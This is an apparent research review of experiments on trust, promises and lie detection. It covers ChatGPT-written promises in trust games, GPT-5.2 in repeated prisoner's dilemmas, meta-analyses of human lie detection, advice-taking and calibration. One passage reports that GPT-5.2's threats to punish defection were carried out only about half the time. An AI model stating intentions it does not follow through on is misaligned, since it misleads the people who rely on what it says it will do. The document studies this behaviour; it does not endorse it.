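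A selfish trustee would never roll, whatever they had promised. A truster who goes in earns £2.50 on average if the trustee rolls and nothing otherwise, so going in pays only if the chance of a roll is above one half.

The researchers compared three groups. In the first, nobody could send messages. In the second, trustees could write to the truster. In the third, trustees could write their own message or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT, and trusters knew this. In a preliminary test, 99 people could not tell ChatGPT's messages from human ones.

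| | No messages | Own words only | Own words or ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees who promised to roll | – | 56% | 82% |
| Trustees who rolled | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| Trusters who went in | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| Average payoff from going in | £1.14 | £1.66 | £1.89 |

The last row, calculated from the share of trustees who rolled, shows that trusters in the third group were too cautious. Going in would have earned them £1.89 on average, against £1.25 for staying out, but only about half went in. Trustees kept their promises about equally often in the two groups with messages (79% and 78%). Bogliacino and colleagues had expected less trustworthy people to delegate the promise to ChatGPT, but found no sign of this.

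Trusters went in after 62% of promises in the second group and 57% in the third, a gap too small to show reliably that the third group believed promises less. Trusters in the third group also expected fewer trustees to roll after a promise, 57% against 63% in the second, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

Trust dropped more clearly when a trustee in the third group sent nothing. Only 9 of the 32 trusters who saw "No Message" went in, although about two-thirds of the silent trustees rolled. A promise now took only a click, so trusters may have been suspicious of anyone who didn't make one. Unlike the receivers in the disclosure experiment, who read too little into silence, these trusters read too much into it, though 32 is a small sample.

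In this experiment, people made every promise and then decided whether to keep it, and ChatGPT at most supplied the words. The results are therefore about trust in people who use AI to write for them, and don't show whether anyone would believe an AI system's promises about its own behaviour.

### Talking to an AI partner

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) made the AI system a player. They had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 30 points if they cooperate and 17 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other gets nothing. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

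A promise to cooperate is more credible here than in the trust game, because keeping it can be in the speaker's interest. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns 5 × 30 = 150 points on average, while defecting throughout earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so each player needs a reason to expect the other to cooperate, and talk can provide it.

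Most participants played seven games against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and knew it was an AI chatbot. One group couldn't chat with it, another chatted once before each game, and a third chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another person.

Participants cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat and in 84% when they chatted once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The conversation mainly changed what people did, because the AI opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten in every group, while only 50 to 65% of participants did so without chat. The groups also differed in location, since the group without chat played in Birmingham and the two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, but a difference between two student populations is unlikely to explain a gap of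 35 points.

In the games that Anwar and Georgalos studied, a listener would have been right to believe GPT-5.2's offers to cooperate but to doubt its threats to punish. They report that players acted as stated in 94 to 98% of cases after announcing that they would cooperate if the other did, but carried out threats to punish a defection only half the time. This pattern seems to describe the AI rather than the participants, to whom they attribute it, because nearly all the announcements and threats came from GPT-5.2. In the games with chat before every round, people wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 threatening messages exchanged with the AI.

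People also seemed to play differently with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which simple strategy best described each group's choices. When participants chatted with another person before every round, 40% fitted tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, and 15% fitted unconditional cooperation. With the AI, nobody fitted tit-for-tat and 40% fitted unconditional cooperation. These estimates are shaky because, until a defection occurs, someone who would punish it plays exactly like someone who would forgive it, and with the AI only about one round in six came after a defection. The difference in unconditional cooperation also falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062).

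Overall, people who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, although the gap was no longer reliable in the last three games. In earlier experiments with a single round and no talk, people cooperated less with machines than with people, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. Talk may have removed it. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Niszczota and colleagues in which talk increased cooperation with language models even in single-round games. Repetition may also have helped, because it makes cooperation worthwhile. The new experiment can't separate the two effects because it had no group in which people played each other without chatting.

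The trust game fits this picture only loosely. When ChatGPT's promises were available, overall trust was between the levels with and without human messages, and not reliably different from either. But the partner was always a person, so the usual machine penalty could not arise.

Cooperation is also only an indirect measure of whether people believe a message. In a single-round experiment by Karpus and colleagues, which Anwar and Georgalos describe, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. They cooperated less because they were more willing to take advantage of the AI, not because they distrusted it. Similarly, someone who cooperates after chatting with GPT-5.2 may believe what it wrote, feel bound by their own promise, or remember that it cooperated in the previous game.

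## How well do people catch lies told by other people, and why no better?

Psychologists ask people whether a speaker is lying, which measures belief more directly than cooperation games do. In the standard experiment, senders lie or tell the truth, for instance about a film they have seen or whether they took money from an envelope. Receivers watch recordings of them and label each statement a truth or a lie. Usually half of the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

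Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of lie-detection experiments, with 24,483 receivers (the people judging whether others were lying). They left out studies in which receivers had training, used a polygraph or already knew the sender. In a typical study, about 40 people judged 16 strangers, each of whom spoke for under a minute. On average, receivers were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, a gap that psychologists call the veracity effect. The gap comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true. Receivers called about 57% of statements true, so they were right more often about truths than about lies.

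Truth bias explains why people judge truths more accurately than lies, but not why their overall accuracy is low. Average sensitivity (d′) was 0.24, and a receiver with that sensitivity and no bias would get only about 55% right.

Few groups of receivers did much better. Three-quarters of the 292 groups scored 58% or less. The best group got 73% right and the worst 31%, but small groups can produce extreme averages by luck. Some researchers think a few individuals are much better at detecting lies. According to *Lie defectives* in Science News, the psychologists O'Sullivan and Ekman found that a minority of psychotherapists quickly spot lies about feelings, and that some police officers readily spot suspects' lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree. Someone who judges only a few statements can score well by chance, and they devised a statistical correction for this. *Distrusting minds,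 skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo as evidence that people differ very little in how accurately they detect lies.

Critics also object that senders in the laboratory often have nothing at stake, and that liars with more to lose might be easier to catch. In 20 studies that varied how much senders wanted to be believed, receivers judged the motivated senders slightly more accurately, but across the whole set of studies, they judged motivated senders no more accurately than unmotivated ones.

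### When most people are honest

Suppose a receiver with these average rates hears 90 honest statements and 10 lies. The receiver recognises about 55 of the honest statements (61% of 90) and about 5 of the lies (47% of 10), and so is right about 60% of the time. The receiver also mistakes the other 35 honest statements for lies, so only about 5 of the 40 statements judged to be lies, or 12%, are lies.

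If q is the base rate of lies, then

Share of verdicts that are right = 0.61(1 − q) + 0.47q

Share of "lie" verdicts that are right = 0.47q / [0.47q + 0.39(1 − q)]

| Base rate of lies | Verdicts that are right | "Lie" verdicts that are right | Verdicts that would be right if the receiver believed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 92% | 10% |

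A "lie" verdict adds little information in any of these settings. When one statement in ten is a lie, the verdict raises the chance that the statement is a lie from 10% to 12%. At these rates, an employer who rejected every applicant who seemed dishonest in an interview would mostly reject honest people.

The calculation assumes that receivers don't become more suspicious when lies are more common. According to Bertram and colleagues, Park and Levine tested this in several experiments and found that changing the proportion of lies affected how often receivers were right, but not how often they called a statement true.

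### Truth-default theory

Receivers in the experiments know that some senders are lying, but in ordinary conversation people often don't consider that possibility. Levine's truth-default theory, set out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), holds that people believe what they are told, without asking whether it is true, unless something triggers suspicion. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, define a trigger as anything that makes someone suspicious, or that turns a suspicion into the conclusion that the speaker is deceptive. A published fact-check can be a trigger, but according to research they cite, recognising the speaker as a well-known politician is not enough to trigger suspicion.

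If the theory is right, the standard experiment overstates how many lies people catch, because asking "Is this person lying?" itself triggers suspicion. Levine argues that without any prompt, people detect almost none of the lies they hear. His favourite example is from psychology experiments, where researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant and the real participants almost never suspect it.

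Believing by default can be better than judging each statement. In the example with 10 lies among 100 statements, someone who believes everything falls for all 10. The average receiver who judges each statement avoids about 5 of those lies, but disbelieves 35 honest people. Judging is therefore worthwhile only if falling for a lie does at least seven and a half times as much harm as disbelieving an honest person. Counting the effort of judging would favor believing even more. If half of the statements are lies, judging is worthwhile even when the two mistakes are equally harmful. Levine similarly concludes that trust works well where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, and that suspicion helps where lies are common or harmful.

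Another explanation of truth bias, from *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* (Schindler and Reinhard, 2015), is that once people wonder whether someone is lying, they weigh the harm of disbelieving a truth against the harm of believing a lie. Wrongly accusing a friend of lying could end the friendship, so most people lean towards "true". A police officer may think it worse to believe a guilty suspect, and studies have found that police officers, like prisoners, tend to call statements lies. This explanation is compatible with truth-default theory, which concerns whether people question honesty in the first place, not how they then decide. But it means that the 57% of "true" verdicts in experiments doesn't measure the default, because the people giving those verdicts had already started to judge.

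### Weak cues, false cues and honest people who look dishonest

One explanation for people's low accuracy is that they look for the wrong things. When asked how to spot a liar, people usually describe someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact, a stereotype that Bond and DePaulo note is found worldwide. But liars don't look away more than honest people, according to a meta-analysis cited by Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*.

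Another reason is that liars and truth-tellers behave very similarly. Verschuere and colleagues also cite a review of 88 behavioural cues, which found that the typical difference between the two groups was a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.10), meaning they overlap by 96%. Someone who judged by one such cue alone, using the best possible cutoff, would be right about 52% of the time. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States spent $900 million on a programme that trained airport staff to screen passengers for 92 cues. Verschuere and colleagues report that such training has had limited success.

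Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested whether people use the wrong cues or the cues are simply weak, by comparing the cues that predict receivers' verdicts with those that predict actual lying. Receivers were much more likely to judge people as lying if they seemed incompetent, for instance (r = 0.59). Levine cites their finding that the more a cue reveals about lying, the more receivers tend to rely on it. People thus seem to use better cues than the shifty eyes they talk about, which suggests that weak cues are the bigger problem. Levine adds that even training people to look for the wrong cues did not push their accuracy below chance. Relying on a useless cue pulls accuracy towards 50%, and receivers start only four points above that.

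Levine's own explanation is based on differences between senders. Receivers judge honesty from a person's overall demeanour, and they tend to agree about who seems honest. "Matched" senders seem honest when they tell the truth and dishonest when they lie, so almost everyone judges them correctly. Almost everyone misjudges "mismatched" senders, such as smooth liars and awkward honest people. This also helps explain why cues are weak. A habit that indicates lying in one person may mean nothing in another, or even indicate honesty, so the differences nearly cancel out across many people.

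Fear of being disbelieved can make an honest person look like a liar. Bond and DePaulo found that people watching video without sound judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had no special motive to be believed, but only 47% when they had one. The motive didn't affect how truthful speakers sounded.

Differences between senders also make experiments with few senders unreliable. Suppose receivers correctly judge 80% of statements by matched senders and 30% of statements by mismatched senders. With equal numbers of each, accuracy would be 55%. But in an experiment with eight senders, accuracy would be 67.5% if six were matched and 42.5% if only two were. Adding more receivers would not help, because they would all be judging the same eight people.

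### Does distrust help?

According to Levine, warning people that a speaker may be lying reduces truth bias, the tendency to believe others too readily, but doesn't eliminate it. People who are warned catch more lies but also wrongly reject more truths, so their overall accuracy stays about the same.

Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, claimed that distrust does active harm. They asked students to squint while watching videos, which was meant to make them distrustful, or to open their eyes wide, which was meant to make them trusting. In the first study, 93 students each watched the same eight people deny stealing money. In the second, 54 students each watched one of four silent clips, and a third group had no instructions about their eyes. The students rated how deceptive each person seemed on a scale from 1 to 7:

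| | Liars | Truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, squinting | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| Study 1, eyes wide | 4.22 | 3.27 |
| Study 2, squinting | 3.19 | 5.31 |
| Study 2, eyes wide | 3.05 | 2.89 |
| Study 2, no instructions | 3.86 | 3.63 |

In both studies, students who squinted thought the truth-tellers were more deceptive than the liars. Stel and colleagues suggest that distrust makes people think more deliberately and so rely more on false beliefs about cues. In the second study, students who mentioned more false cues gave higher ratings of deceptiveness, though this accounted for only part of the effect.

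Levine doubts both the result and the explanation. In hundreds of earlier results, people scored slightly above chance, while this reversal is one of the largest effects in the field. A cue such as blinking or posture tells you almost nothing, so relying on it should produce random guesses rather than consistently wrong answers. Stel and colleagues point out that one false belief is misleading, since people expect liars to move their hands more and liars move them less, but Levine thinks no such cue is strong enough to produce so large an effect. He suspects the few senders in these studies were unusual.

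Unusual senders can't fully explain the first study's result, because both groups watched the same eight people and reached opposite conclusions. But the study may not have tested distrust at all. If squinting had made the students distrustful, they should have rated people as more deceptive overall. Averaged over liars and truth-tellers, their ratings were 3.71 with squinted eyes and 3.75 with wide eyes. The second study did find higher ratings among students who squinted, but it had only about nine students for each combination of instruction and type of sender. Together, the two studies are weak evidence against the older finding that suspicion reduces one kind of mistake but increases another.

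Bertram and colleagues tested whether people who are generally more trusting also believe more of what they hear, in three preregistered studies with 679 people. Participants first answered questions about how readily they trust others. Later, in the first two studies, they judged statements that an earlier test had shown to be hard to judge as true or false, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". In the second study, the researchers attributed these statements to earlier participants. In the third, people judged short witness statements about thefts and traffic offences.

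General trust did not predict how often people said "true" in any of Bertram and colleagues' studies. More trusting people expected fewer lies from others, but that expectation didn't predict their verdicts either. A 2024 study by Levine and colleagues, which Bertram and colleagues cite, did find a stronger truth bias in more trusting people, though they were no more or less accurate. The results may differ because Bertram and colleagues showed people written statements without a visible speaker, and general trust may matter more when the speaker is visible. Neither study gives reason to think that distrustful people are better at catching lies.

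### What does raise accuracy

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch liars by watching them. Levine argues that people detect lies much better when they can check what someone says against facts, know enough about the situation to tell whether the story is plausible, consider the speaker's motives, or persuade the speaker to be honest. Most experiments rule all of this out. For example, a participant who watches a stranger talk about a film for 52 seconds can't check the stranger's claims with anyone else and doesn't know what the stranger usually likes.

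Professional fact-checkers judge statements almost entirely by their content. Markowitz and colleagues took 513 statements by Donald Trump that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and looked for them in *The Washington Post*'s database. The newspaper had checked 77% of them, and the two organisations almost always agreed that a statement was false or misleading, though less often on how bad it was. The newspaper's database contained only statements that it considered false or misleading, which makes the agreement less impressive. Fact-checking also can't show on its own that someone lied, because a politician may believe a false claim.

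Interviewers may ask unexpected questions, encourage the speaker to say more, or make the interview mentally demanding, hoping that liars will struggle more than truth-tellers. Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the accuracy of this approach at 60%, or 55% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successful results, which is hardly better than the 54% for people with no special method. Questions can also make a story easier to check, and they probably help more when the interviewer has independent evidence to compare with the answers.

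Verschuere and colleagues tried something simpler. Instead of asking people to weigh many cues, they told them to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. In two of their nine studies, 338 people read alibis in which students described what they had been doing on campus. The liars had just staged the theft of an exam. Some readers judged whether each alibi was truthful, using any cue they liked. Others rated only its detail, or only whether someone could check it, for example because the student had paid by card or met a witness. The researchers averaged the ratings of each alibi and classified it as true if the average was high enough, using a cut-off taken from the other study:

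| What readers judged | Alibis classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness, using any cue | 50–52% |
| Amount of detail | 65–67% |
| Whether someone could check it | 69–70% |

These figures describe the pooled ratings of many readers, not what one reader would achieve. In a more realistic test, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They correctly classified 91% of truthful accounts and 67% of deceptive ones, or 79% overall. In another study, ratings of detail separated truths from lies far better than ratings of how often speakers looked away.

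Verschuere and colleagues also claimed that one good cue works better than several. In their last study, people who judged by detail alone were right 66% of the time, against 59% for people who also considered three other cues, such as whether the speaker admitted to forgetting something. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. People who rated detail alone and had an explicit rule for turning the rating into a verdict were right 67% of the time, against 64% for those who used several cues. People who used detail alone without an explicit rule were right 62% of the time. Zickfeld and Elbæk count the first result as a successful replication, but their data are only slightly more likely if using one cue is better than if it makes no difference (a Bayes factor of 1.23). All three groups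 did much better than the usual 54%, so the replication is stronger evidence for looking at detail than for ignoring everything else.

Detail can also mislead. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, Arabic speakers watched an interview with either one truthful person or one liar. Of those who saw the liar, 43% recognised the deception without special instructions, but only 23% did when told to look for detail. The instruction also made the interviewee seem more believable. With a single liar, the result may reflect that person more than the method, but it shows that a liar who tells a full story can mislead people who look for detail. Similarly, *I Told You So!* reports that people who knew which verbal cues are valid were modestly better at recognising truths, but not lies.

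*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* describes the total amount of detail as probably the most revealing verbal cue, but unsuitable for practical use. Researchers usually measure it by transcribing an interview and counting each piece of information, which a border guard has no time to do. Quick ratings, like those of the four interviewers, avoid the counting but still require a sensible cut-off. A score of 6 out of 10 worked for those accounts, but nobody knows whether it would work for a job applicant or a frightened witness. Verschuere and colleagues also told some participants to lie, and they acknowledge that people with more at stake might add details to make a lie convincing.

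### When there are only words

People judge whether someone is lying almost as accurately when they can't see the speaker's face. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, accuracy was 54% with picture and sound, 53% with sound alone and 50.5% with picture alone. In experiments that compared formats directly, people judged transcripts about as accurately as recordings with sound, and more accurately than silent video. They were more suspicious of transcripts than of video with sound, although only five comparisons support that finding.

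Judging demeanour is the only one of these ways to detect a lie that depends on a face or voice, and it is the least useful. Considering motives requires knowing what the speaker stands to gain, which a reader may not know about an anonymous reviewer. Strategic questions work in writing as long as the source answers. Checking a claim requires only the words and some independent evidence, and it exposes errors as well as lies.

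People can judge how detailed a statement is from its words alone, but using detail to detect lies assumes that honest speakers can and will give more of it than liars. In the studies by Verschuere and colleagues, speakers described recent events, and the honest ones had real memories of them and were willing to share them. Detail would be a poor guide to the honesty of any person or machine that can describe an invented event as fully as a real one.

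## How do people learn which other people to believe?

In lie-detection experiments, participants usually judge a stranger they hear only once. In everyday life, people get much of their information from colleagues, relatives and doctors they have dealt with before, so they can also consider a source's track record, or how often it has been right with them before. Researchers mostly study how people use track records through experiments on advice rather than lies, in which the advisors have nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

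### How far people follow advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) estimates something, such as the number of calories in an orange, then sees another person's estimate and may revise their own. The usual measure of reliance in these experiments is the weight on advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), a judge who first estimates 150, hears advice of 163 and settles on 155 has moved 5/13 of the way towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.38.

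People commonly move an average of 20% to 30% of the way from their own estimate towards an advisor's, according to Himmelstein and Budescu. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found somewhat higher figures. People moved 32% of the way when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality.

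If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the judge to give the advice is 0.5. Averaging the two estimates lets some of their errors cancel, which halves the judge's average squared error. A weight of 0.3 still cuts it by 42%. Giving advice too little weight loses more of the benefit when the advisor is an expert. If the advisor's average squared error is a quarter of the judge's, the best weight is 0.8, which cuts the judge's error by 80%, while a weight of 0.3 cuts it by only 49%.

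*Context of advice*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis, notes that people give advice less weight than they should where researchers can work out the right weight, as in Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. In many experiments, nobody can say exactly what the right weight is, because it depends on how accurate the person receiving the advice has reason to think the advisor is.

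Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight on advice. Himmelstein and Budescu's model allows a judge to ignore the advice, adopt it outright or compromise. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or that three people in ten adopt it and the rest ignore it.

People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's, as Yaniv (2012) describes. Hugo Mercier, a psychologist who studies reasoning, suggests in a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* that favouring our own beliefs makes evolutionary sense because our own minds work for our benefit, while other people may want to mislead us. Participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but they may be following a habit that protects them elsewhere.

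Protection against deception doesn't fully explain how people weigh opinions. Yaniv reports that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight. Someone who feared deception should trust the larger group more, because eight unconnected people are less likely than two to share a reason to mislead.

### Checking what people say, or believing it by default

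*Epistemic Vigilance*, which Mercier co-wrote with Sperber and others, argues that people have a set of mental mechanisms for screening what others tell them. Some assess the source's competence and honesty, and others assess the content, for example by comparing a claim with what the listener already believes.

Vigilance need not be deliberate or constant. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us and pay them little attention, but notice when one is about to. Although the vigilance theory sounds like the opposite of Levine's truth-default theory, both allow people to believe most statements without stopping to think.

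Levine thinks people start by accepting a statement, whereas Sperber thinks they believe it only after it passes a quick check. Levine's example of the undercover research assistant fits both theories, since an assistant who behaves normally would pass a quick check. Levine's theory also requires people to notice triggers for suspicion, which is itself a modest form of vigilance. To separate the theories, an experiment would have to show whether people check even statements that give them no reason for suspicion.

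Some forms of vigilance appear early in life. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. Children did not understand until four that what a known liar told them was false. They also began to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive at around four, and improved over the next two years.

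Listeners who screen claims by their content will reject true ones when their own beliefs are wrong. Mercier thinks argument reduces this problem, because listeners who won't accept an opinion on trust may accept it after hearing the reasons. The reasons also give them the information that, according to Yaniv, they were missing.

### What a disagreement reveals about the speaker

When a speaker contradicts a listener's belief, the listener has to decide how much to doubt the belief and how much to doubt the speaker. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, can give both amounts at once.

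Suppose a listener is 90% sure that a claim is true, but a speaker says it is false. The speaker is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to be guessing. There are four possible explanations, because the claim may be true or false and the speaker may be of either type. The probability of each is the product of three numbers: how likely the claim was to be true or false, how likely the speaker was to be of that type, and how likely such a speaker would then be to contradict the claim.

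| | Speaker is accurate | Speaker is guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 0.270 |
| Claim is false | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.340 |

The listener's confidence in the claim should fall a little, from 90% to 0.270 / 0.340, or about 79%. The chance that the speaker is the accurate one should fall much more, from 50% to 0.090 / 0.340, or about 26%.

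Even a listener who reasons perfectly can therefore lose trust in a correct speaker who disagrees with them. If the same speaker contradicts a second, unrelated claim that the listener is also 90% sure of, the listener's estimate of the chance that the speaker is accurate falls to 11%. A third contradiction lowers the listener's confidence in the claim being contradicted only from 90% to 88%. If the listener was wrong all three times, they now give almost no weight to a speaker who could have corrected them.

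Finding out whether the claim is true prevents this. The chance that the speaker is accurate rises to 64% if the listener learns after the first disagreement that the claim was false, and falls to 17% if it was true. Disagreement also lowers this chance less when the listener is unsure of the claim. A listener who was only 60% sure should still put the chance that the speaker is accurate at 46%.

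The example leaves out liars. Including them would make disagreement count more against a speaker, because a liar who knows the answer would contradict a listener who is probably right.

### Learning with and without the answers

When people find out the correct answers, they quickly learn who gives good advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments measured how much weight people gave to advice and how much they would pay for it. Advisors soon acquired reputations, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

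The Bayesian example also produces this asymmetry, so it isn't necessarily a bias against advisors. Suppose the listener thinks an advisor is equally likely to be 90% accurate or guessing. One wrong answer lowers the chance that the advisor is the accurate kind from 50% to 17%, because an accurate advisor is rarely wrong. It then takes three right answers to bring that chance back above 50%, because an advisor who is guessing is still right half the time.

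Expectations can also distort learning in an advisor's favour. People who start out believing in an advisor's expertise may give too much weight to the advisor's successes and explain away failures (Leong, 2017).

Often nobody reveals the answer, as when someone asks a friend or a chatbot about a subject they know little about. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, suggest that people then judge advisors by whether they agree with them, especially on questions where they feel confident. If the judge is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, and their errors on two-option questions are independent, then

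Chance that they agree = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on 54%. The judge can therefore tell which advisor is better by how often they agree, although both will seem less accurate than they are and the difference between them will shrink from 20 points to 8. A judge who is guessing agrees with every advisor half the time, so people who know nothing about a subject can't choose advisors this way.

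Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with a visual task. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, said which had more and how sure they were, heard a virtual advisor's opinion, and then gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time before hearing advice. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

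In the first experiment, 46 people each met four advisors, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Participants followed the better advisors more, whether or not they received feedback. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, mostly because this advisor rarely repeated the participant's mistakes. Another was right only 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, because this advisor usually made the same mistakes.

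With feedback, accuracy had a larger effect than agreement on how competent participants thought the advisors were, though they still favoured advisors who agreed with them. Without feedback, agreement strongly affected these ratings and accuracy had no detectable effect. Accurate advisors still influenced participants' decisions somewhat more, but agreement had a larger effect on those decisions too.

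A third experiment tested whether participants' confidence matters. All three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed more when participants felt sure and another when they felt unsure. Participants with feedback gave the lowest ratings to the advisor who agreed more when they felt sure, and whose advice therefore told them little new. Participants without feedback rated that advisor highest. This fits the Bayesian example, in which disagreement lowers a speaker's credibility more when the listener is more confident, but the difference in ratings between that advisor and the one who agreed more when participants felt unsure was not statistically reliable.

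Trusting people because they agree with you is most dangerous when you share the same mistakes, for instance because you read the same news. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated groups whose members judged one another by agreement. Members with the same bias came to trust each other and distrust everyone else, but only when they lacked feedback.

### Speakers who are sure and wrong

People find confident speakers more persuasive, which is reasonable if speakers are confident only when they have good grounds. But *Trust is a two-way street* notes that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy even though the two are weakly related at best, and even when advisors exaggerate their confidence to gain influence.

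People lose more credibility for an error when they were confident about it. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments that found this effect with witness testimony. In one, summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants believed the unconfident one more.

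Tenney and colleagues explain this by the speaker's calibration, or how well a speaker's confidence matches how often they are right. (Trust calibration is about the listener's reliance.) Suppose half of all witnesses say "I'm certain" only when they have a 99% chance of being right, while the other half say it just as often but are right only 70% of the time. A witness who says "I'm certain" and is wrong has a 97% chance of belonging to the second group. If both groups are right 70% of the time when they say "I think", a listener can't tell from a mistake made with "I think" which group the witness belongs to.

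A witness's confident error casts doubt on everything else they say with confidence. In later experiments with opposing accident witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that whom people believed depended on the witnesses' calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed.

Judging a speaker's calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy, is harder than noticing their confidence. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that five- and six-year-olds, like adults, used both a speaker's confidence and their accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only adults trusted poorly calibrated speakers less. Adults can do this only after they learn of a speaker's errors. Before then, a speaker who is always certain benefits from sounding knowledgeable.

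### Regaining trust after deception

An advisor who makes an honest mistake may still mean well, but one who deceives has shown that their words are a poor guide to what they will do. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested whether trust recovers as well after deception as after selfish behaviour alone.

In one experiment, 262 people played seven rounds of a trust game, supposedly with the same partner. In each round, participants could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. In fact, the researchers had scripted the same partner behaviour for everyone. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even if they kept their money.

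The partner also sent half the participants a false promise before each of the first two rounds. The first promise read, "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before the third round, the partner sent some participants in each half a new promise to return $9 every time, an apology, or both, and sent the others no message.

The table shows how deception and the new promise changed the percentage of participants who passed their money, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model:

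| Change in percentage points | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deception, no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| New promise, no earlier deception | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| New promise after deception | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |

At the start of round 3, deceived participants were no less willing to pass than those who had seen only selfish behaviour, but their trust then recovered much more slowly. A new promise sped up recovery when the partner had not lied before, but did little at first when the partner had. Without earlier deception, the promise made almost no difference by round 6, because the partner's fair behaviour was by then persuasive on its own.

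The apology did not reliably affect passing. The person apologising admitted taking too much money but did not mention the false promises, explain the behaviour or offer compensation, so a fuller apology might have worked better.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust "never fully recovers" after deception. That goes beyond what they observed, because the game lasted only seven rounds and their long-run gap of 37 points is a projection from the model. The false promises also raised the share of participants who passed in round 2 by 35 points, so more of the deceived participants passed and got nothing back. The experiment can't separate the effect of being lied to from the effect of losing out more often.

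The experiment also doesn't compare a lie with a promise that someone made sincerely and later broke. The partner broke both early promises immediately, and participants had good reason to think the promises were never sincere. Someone who meant to keep a promise but couldn't might regain trust more easily.

Trust may recover even more slowly outside the laboratory. These participants saw the partner return $9 round after round, whether or not they had passed any money, but people who stop dealing with someone after a lie may never find out that the person has become honest.

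## When do AI systems say what they have reason to think false?

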